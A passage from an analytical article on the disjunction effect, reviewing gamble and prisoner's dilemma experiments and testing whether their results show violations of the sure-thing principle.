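| Online, unknown first (415) | 27 | 47 | 47 | 81 |

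In 1992, participants who refused the second gamble in only one condition mostly did so when the first outcome was unknown. Tversky and Shafir took this as evidence that unreliable answers did not explain the effect. The later data don't support that argument. In Salzburg, a single refusal was about as likely after a loss as in the unknown condition. In the online study, people who refused only once did so most often after a win, presumably to keep what they had gained.

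The later answers also differ from those of 1992 in how closely people's choices in the unknown condition are related to their choices in the informed ones. The next table shows the share of people who accepted in the unknown condition, grouped by their answers in the informed conditions.

| Experiment | Accepted after both results | Accepted after one | Accepted after neither |
|---|---|---|---|
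| Original, 1992 | 35% | 37% | 33% |
| Salzburg, third experiment | 77% | 27% | 14% |
| Wichita, coin | 57% | 42% | 7% |
| Online, informed first | 82% | 63% | 28% |
| Online, unknown first | 83% | 68% | 44% |

In every repetition, people who accepted in both informed conditions were much more likely than others to accept in the unknown one, as one would expect if some people like gambling more than others. This link was absent in the 1992 experiment, although 98 students should have been enough to detect one as strong as in the later experiments. The 17 days between the first and last questions may have weakened it. In the later experiments, people answered everything in one sitting, so they could remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent, which may also have hidden some violations of the sure-thing principle.

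Broekaert and colleagues treat each answer as a random draw from a person's underlying tendency to gamble, so they reject Lambdin and Burdsal's method of selecting the people who accepted twice. Someone who accepts 80 per cent of the time in every condition may accept after a win and after a loss, yet still has a 20 per cent chance of refusing when the result is unknown. That refusal would look like a violation of the sure-thing principle even though not knowing the result had no effect on them. In the online group that saw the informed gambles first, 18 per cent of those who accepted both refused when they did not know the result.

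The repetitions also fit better with the idea that people have consistent preferences but make occasional errors. If the error rate is constant, such people should accept the gamble after both a win and a loss but refuse it in the unknown condition at most 15 per cent of the time, well below the 27 per cent found in 1992. In the later experiments, the figures were 9 per cent in Salzburg, 16 per cent in Wichita, and 8 and 7 per cent online. The Wichita figure exceeds the limit by only one person. To produce the 8 per cent, people would have to give the wrong answer at least one time in ten, which is plausible for quick decisions about imaginary money.

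A better test would be to ask people the same question more than once. If someone who accepts twice after a win often refuses the third time, a refusal when they do not know the result is weak evidence of a violation. If they nearly always accept after a win but refuse when they do not know the result, the evidence is much stronger. The St Petersburg experiment could have provided some of this information, because a student who answers seven questions drawn from three versions must see at least one version more than once. But its published results give only group rates, and Gelastopoulos and Le Mens criticise it, among other studies, for ignoring how individual people answered.

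## The prisoner's dilemma experiments

Most replications of the two-stage gamble have failed to reproduce the large effect reported in 1992, and theorists now rely heavily on prisoner's dilemma data from the same year. In the prisoner's dilemma, the unknown is another player's choice rather than the result of a coin toss. Researchers have found the disjunction effect more consistently in this game, but it is a less clean test than the gamble because players may care about each other or act as if their own choice affected the other's.

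### The game and the 1992 experiment

The name comes from a story about two prisoners held apart with no way to communicate. One of the games Shafir and Tversky used had these payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You 75, other 75 | You 25, other 85 |
| You defect | You 85, other 25 | You 30, other 30 |

A player earns 10 points more by defecting than by cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 5 more if the other defects. But if both defect, each gets 30 points, whereas each would get 75 if both cooperated. Under the sure-thing principle, a player who would defect in either case should also defect without knowing the other's move.

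Shafir and Tversky's 80 participants played a series of such games for real payoffs. *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds that they received no feedback and met a new opponent each time, supposedly another participant picked at random. Busemeyer and colleagues point out that the opponent was actually a computer. The change of opponent matters because cooperation can benefit players who meet repeatedly and can reward or punish each other later.

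Participants played each game in three versions. They defected 97 per cent of the time when told that the other player had defected, 84 per cent when told that the other had cooperated, and 63 per cent when not told. Researchers have tried to match these rates with both classical and quantum models. Defection was the majority choice in all three versions, whereas in the gamble the majority choice changed with the condition.

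Shafir and Tversky explained this in much the same way as the gamble. Hristova and Grinberg (2010) summarise the argument in *Testing Two Explanations for the Disjunction Effect in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. A player who knows the other cooperated can defect to get the highest payoff, and one who knows the other defected can defect to avoid the lowest payoff and to punish. A player who doesn't know the other's move has no definite reason to choose either option.

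### What the three rates show

Unlike the group rates in the gamble, those in the prisoner's dilemma are not compatible with a population in which nobody violated the sure-thing principle. The disjunction law requires a defection rate of at least 81 per cent when the other player's choice is unknown. The observed rate was 63 per cent, so at least 18 per cent of cases violated the principle.

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens apply the law to the 1992 gamble but not to the game. The 18 per cent is a calculation from the published rates, and neither pair of researchers reported it.

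The figure is a share of cases, not of people, where a case is one game that one participant saw in all three versions. About a fifth of the participants might therefore have violated the principle every time, or most of them might have done so now and then. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the sampling error on the shortfall would be only about 7 points even if each person's games were counted as a single answer.

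The true share of violations is probably higher than the minimum. It could be as high as 37 per cent, if everyone who cooperated without knowing the other player's move would have defected in both informed conditions. If the three answers were unrelated, as they seemed to be in the 1992 gamble, it would be 0.97 × 0.84 × 0.37, or 30 per cent. A share above the minimum also fits Shafir and Tversky's own reading of the individual choices, since *Thinking through uncertainty* describes "many subjects" who defected in both informed conditions and cooperated in the unknown one.

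Careless answers cannot easily explain these cases. If everyone obeyed the principle but gave the wrong answer equally often in every condition, the error rate could be no higher than 3 per cent, because players who knew that the other had defected cooperated only that often. At most 0.03 × 0.97 × 0.97, or 2.8 per cent, of cases would then show defection in both informed conditions and cooperation in the unknown one. For mistakes to explain the cases, they would have to be far more common when players did not know the other's move, as Nobandegani and colleagues assume in their model of players who imagine a single payoff for each option.

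The evidence that people violate the sure-thing principle is therefore stronger in the prisoner's dilemma than in the gamble. Whether these players are making a mistake depends on what they want and on how they think their own choice is connected to the other player's.

### Fairness and good faith

Points may not measure everything that players value. *Context, conflict, weights, and identities* notes that people care about fairness and cooperation even with strangers. Some participants in 1992 evidently did, since in at least 13 per cent of cases the player cooperated with a known cooperator but not with a known defector.

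That kind of fairness does not account for the 18 per cent, however. Someone who returns cooperation chooses differently in the two informed conditions, so the principle leaves their choice in the unknown condition open, and the calculation already allows for them. The remaining cases involve players who defected even against a known cooperator. If they had cared only about how the points were shared, they would have had no reason to cooperate when they did not know the other's choice.

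Anyone defending these choices has to suppose that the same pair of moves means something different when the other player's move is unknown. Cooperating before you know what the other has done may be an offer of trust, while cooperating with someone who has already moved is a gift. Shafir and Tversky discuss a related idea, which Hristova and Grinberg describe as a change of perspective. A player who knows the other's move has only one column of the table left to consider, and that player's own choice determines the result. A player who does not know must look at the whole table, where the best result for the pair stands out.

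An experiment by Busemeyer and colleagues makes simple kindness less likely as the cause. They told players truthfully that their opponents were computer programs, which gain nothing from generosity. Players still cooperated 34 per cent of the time when they did not know the program's move, compared with 37 per cent in 1992. Some people may treat computers like people, but if kindness were the cause, cooperation would probably have fallen by more than 3 percentage points.

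### Acting as if the other will do the same

Shafir and Tversky also suggest that players engage in quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if they could influence an event although they know they cannot. Busemeyer and colleagues explain how this might work in the game. You suppose that the other player thinks much as you do, so whichever move you lean towards, they probably lean towards too. Cooperating together is worth 75 points and defecting together only 30, so you cooperate. Once you learn the other's move, that comparison is irrelevant, and you defect.

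It is possible to work out how strong the supposed link would have to be. Let q be the probability, in the player's mind, that the other will make the same move. Then

value of cooperating = 75q + 25(1 − q)

value of defecting = 30q + 85(1 − q)

Cooperating is better when q is more than 60/105, or about 57 per cent. The next table shows the expected points for a player who sees no link between the two players' moves and thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and for one who puts q at 60 per cent.

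| What the player believes | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| The other has cooperated | 75 | 85 |
| The other has defected | 25 | 30 |
| Unknown, no link between the moves | 50 | 57.5 |
| Unknown, 60% chance of the same move | 55 | 52 |

The player in the last row defects in both informed conditions and cooperates in the unknown one, while maximising expected utility with ordinary probabilities. The proof of the sure-thing principle does not apply, because it requires the chance that the other cooperates to be the same whichever move the player makes. This player puts that chance at 60 per cent if they cooperate and 40 per cent if they defect. The arguments against Bayesian models exclude models in which players treat the other's move as independent of their own and the averaging assumption holds, or in which everyone has the same tastes and is equally prone to error in every condition.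 They do not exclude a model in which some players, like this one, believe that the other's move is linked to their own.

The belief may be reasonable. If students tend to think alike, your own leaning towards cooperation is some evidence that the other student leans the same way, even though your choice does not cause theirs. The principle applies under Pearl's version of the independence condition, which concerns only causes, but not under Jeffrey's stricter version. If Pearl's version is right, cooperating is a mistake for a player who wants points.

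Quasi-magical thinking also gives a reason why payoffs should affect cooperation even though defecting always pays more. Hristova and Grinberg write T for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. The cooperation index is

CI = (R − P) / (T − S)

and the player above should cooperate when q is more than 1/(1 + CI). The index is 45/60 = 0.75 in the 1992 game. In a game with an index of 0.5, q would have to be more than 67 per cent. Nobandegani and colleagues report that Rapoport and Chammah found in 1965 that cooperation rises in a straight line with the index, and that several later studies agree. Their own model, in which nobody believes in a link, produces almost the same straight line, so this finding fits quasi-magical thinking without favouring it.

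The evidence for magical thinking is better outside games. Arad, who studies people's feeling that the universe punishes them for asking too much, cites a 1984 experiment by Quattrone and Tversky. Participants in a medical test chose actions that would produce a favourable diagnosis, such as a strong heart, although the actions could not change their health. The economists Daley and Sadowski (2017) developed a formal theory of magical thinking, which they had earlier circulated as a foundation for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

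Shafir and Tversky use Newcomb's problem to make the same point. Taking only the closed box corresponds to cooperating, and the very reliable predictor's prediction corresponds to the other player's move. With $1 million at stake in the closed box and $1,000 in the other, the formula favours taking one box if the prediction has more than a 50.05 per cent chance of matching the choice. But the predictor's record is evidence that prediction and choice go together, while a player who meets a stranger once has much weaker evidence that their moves will match, so cooperation is easier to call a mistake than taking one box.

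### Repeating the game

Li and Taplin repeated the experiment in 2002, again with a computer posing as a person. Defection rates were 83 per cent when players knew that the other had defected, 66 per cent when they knew that the other had cooperated, and 60 per cent when they did not know. Players still defected least when they did not know, but the gap between that rate and the rate when they knew the other had cooperated was only 6 points, compared with 21 in 1992.

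Busemeyer and colleagues wanted a stronger test without the deception. They paid 88 students at Indiana University between $5 and $20, depending on their results, to play 40 games against programs. Eighteen of these were prisoner's dilemmas, with six payoff tables that each appeared three times. The 88 students and six tables gave 528 cases. Players defected 66 per cent of the time when they did not know the other player's move, against 91 and 84 per cent when they did. Both differences were far too large to be due to chance.

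The order of the games may have exaggerated the effect. Players saw the unknown version of each payoff table before either of the informed versions. If they learned to defect as the session went on, they would have cooperated more in the unknown condition simply because it came earlier. In the gamble, however, Broekaert and colleagues found a reverse effect when people answered the unknown version first, so putting that version first does not always produce a disjunction effect.

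Hristova and Grinberg tested whether players cooperate because the game is hard to work out. Each of 33 participants played against a computer, with some payoffs in round numbers, such as 100, 90, 40 and 30, and others in awkward ones, such as 106, 94, 41 and 32. The cooperation index, which is calculated from the payoffs, was about 0.7 throughout. They told another 27 participants that the computer had fixed all its moves before the session, which should make players less likely to feel that they could influence those moves.

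The last column of the table below gives the lowest unknown rate that the disjunction law allows, calculated from the two informed rates.

| Experiment | Told the other defected | Told the other cooperated | Not told | Lowest rate allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 97% | 84% | 63% | 81% |
| Li and Taplin | 83% | 66% | 60% | 49% |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 91% | 84% | 66% | 75% |
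| Hristova and Grinberg, awkward payoffs | 88% | 89% | 73% | 77% |
| Same, round payoffs | 94% | 84% | 80% | 78% |
| Awkward payoffs, moves fixed in advance | 93% | 88% | 79% | 81% |
| Round payoffs, moves fixed in advance | 90% | 84% | 86% | 74% |

The unknown rate is below both informed rates in every row but the last, a much more consistent result than the gamble has given. But fewer violations of the sure-thing principle can be shown from the rates than this pattern might suggest. In the Indiana experiment, at least 9 per cent of the 528 cases, or about 48, violated it. Li and Taplin's rates could come from players who all obeyed it. The shortfalls of 4 and 2 points in Hristova and Grinberg's games are too small to mean much, since each comes from about 30 people who played three games in each condition.

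Hristova and Grinberg concluded that complexity is a major cause of the effect, because the unknown rate differed statistically significantly from both informed rates only with awkward payoffs and the usual instructions. Eye-movement recordings support the idea that players had less to think about in some conditions. Players looked at their possible payoffs for 2.3 seconds on average when the numbers were awkward and 1.9 seconds when they were round. Players who knew the computer's move paid little attention to the payoffs it ruled out, so they had two numbers to compare instead of four.

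However, an effect that is significant in one set of games but not in another is weak evidence that the two sets differ. Cooperation when players did not know the computer's move fell from 27 per cent to 20 with round payoffs, 21 with fixed moves and 14 with both. The trend is consistent but not large for groups of this size. The fixed-moves instruction also did more than remove a feeling of influence. Players who read it spent about a third less time looking at the payoffs, and Hristova and Grinberg do not know why. Awkward numbers also cannot be the main cause of the effect in the 1992 and Indiana experiments. The effect was larger there, yet the payoffs in the 1992 game shown above (75, 25, 85 and 30) and in an example from the Indiana experiment (25, 20, 10 and 5) are easy to compare.

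Croson, whose experiments with guesses are described next, rejected complexity as a cause, but Hristova and Grinberg object that the games in that test were not prisoner's dilemmas. Li, Taplin and Zhang proposed another explanation in 2007, that players who find it hard to rank their own payoffs treat them as equal and consider the other player's point of view instead.

Players in several of these experiments saw all three versions of each game, so a better use of the existing data would be to count exactly how many players violated the principle. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens complain that the published analyses use only group rates for the Indiana experiment, Hristova and Grinberg's, a 2010 experiment by Li and three colleagues, and a replication that Tesar published in 2020. In 1992 the individual answers to the gamble changed what one could conclude from its group rates, and individual answers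 might do the same here.

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens also list experiments that Waddup and colleagues published in 2021. These used a variant of the game in which every pair of moves leaves one player wishing to have chosen differently, so no move earns more points whatever the other player does. A player who wants points would choose differently in the two informed conditions, so the sure-thing principle does not constrain the choice in the unknown one. The experiments instead test whether people respond to context in ways that classical models cannot match.

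### Asking players to guess

In the experiments described so far, researchers told players what the other player had done. Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, instead asked some players to guess what the other would do, and let others play without guessing. They played against real people. Busemeyer and colleagues give the defection rates, averaged over a symmetric and an asymmetric version of the dilemma. The rate was 67 per cent among players who guessed that the other would defect, 32 per cent among those who guessed that the other would cooperate, and 30 per cent among those who made no guess.

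The defection rate among players who were not asked to guess was 30 per cent, only 2 points below the lower of the other two rates. This comparison understates the effect, because the overall rate among players who guessed must have been between 32 and 67 per cent. If they had guessed each move equally often, it would have been about 50 per cent.

Bayesian models have more difficulty explaining the results when players guess their opponent's move than when players are told it. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens's objection to the averaging assumption does not cover guessing, and a guess gives a player no new information. In a Bayesian model where people already have a belief and merely state it, players who guess and players who don't should defect equally often. The defection rate among players who don't guess should therefore be a weighted average of the rates among those who guess that their opponent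 will defect and those who guess that their opponent will cooperate.

A Bayesian can still reply that the question prompts people to think about the other player for the first time, or to form a belief they did not have. This would fit Tversky and Shafir's view that people fail to consider each outcome unless something leads them to. Once asked about the other's move, more players may notice that defecting earns them more. Croson also found the effect in a game that is not a dilemma, which the appeal of mutual cooperation can't easily explain.

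The gap between 67 and 32 per cent should also be interpreted cautiously, because the players chose their own guesses. Someone who intends to cooperate may expect others to do the same, and someone who intends to defect may justify it by expecting others to defect. The gap here is 35 points, whereas the two informed rates were only 13 points apart in the 1992 experiment, where players could not choose what they learned. Tesar (2016), in *How do the social norms and expectations about others influence individual behavior*, built a quantum model in which expectations and choices influence each other, and tested it on a prisoner's dilemma that people played once.

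Tesar designed a new experiment because existing results did not allow a test of such models without adjustable parameters. In *A quantum model of strategic decision-making explains the disjunction effect* (2020), Tesar concludes that the quantum model is viable but also finds a substantial difference between women and men. Group rates may therefore average over people with different preferences, though Busemeyer and colleagues found no significant effect of gender in the Indiana experiment.

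More recent work mostly reanalyses older results. Busemeyer, Asano and Lu (2025), in *Explaining interference effects in prisoner dilemma games*, compare eight quantum models on five findings, including the disjunction effect, the influence of predictions on choices, the order of questions and the effect of promises that cost nothing to make. Quantum probability alone does not determine what players will do, since all eight models use it, and much of the explanation comes from added assumptions about beliefs and payoffs. Nasu and Maruyama recommend measuring how strongly players expect the other to defect, which would provide more information than the guesses Croson asked players to make.
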